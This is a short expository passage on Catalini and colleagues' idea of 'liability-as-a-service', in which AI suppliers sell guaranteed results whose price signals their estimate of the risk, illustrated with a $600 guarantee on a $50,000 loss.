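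Catalini and colleagues expect some suppliers to sell a guaranteed result instead of an AI tool, which they call "liability-as-a-service". That could help people who can't check a design, because they would no longer have to judge it themselves. They could also infer the supplier's estimate of the risk from the price. If a supplier charges $600 to cover the full $50,000 loss from a faulty production run and doesn't expect to lose money on the guarantee, it must believe the risk is no more than 1.2%. But the guarantee has to cover the whole loss rather than just refund a $20 subscription, last long enough for slow faults to appear, and come from a company that can afford to pay.
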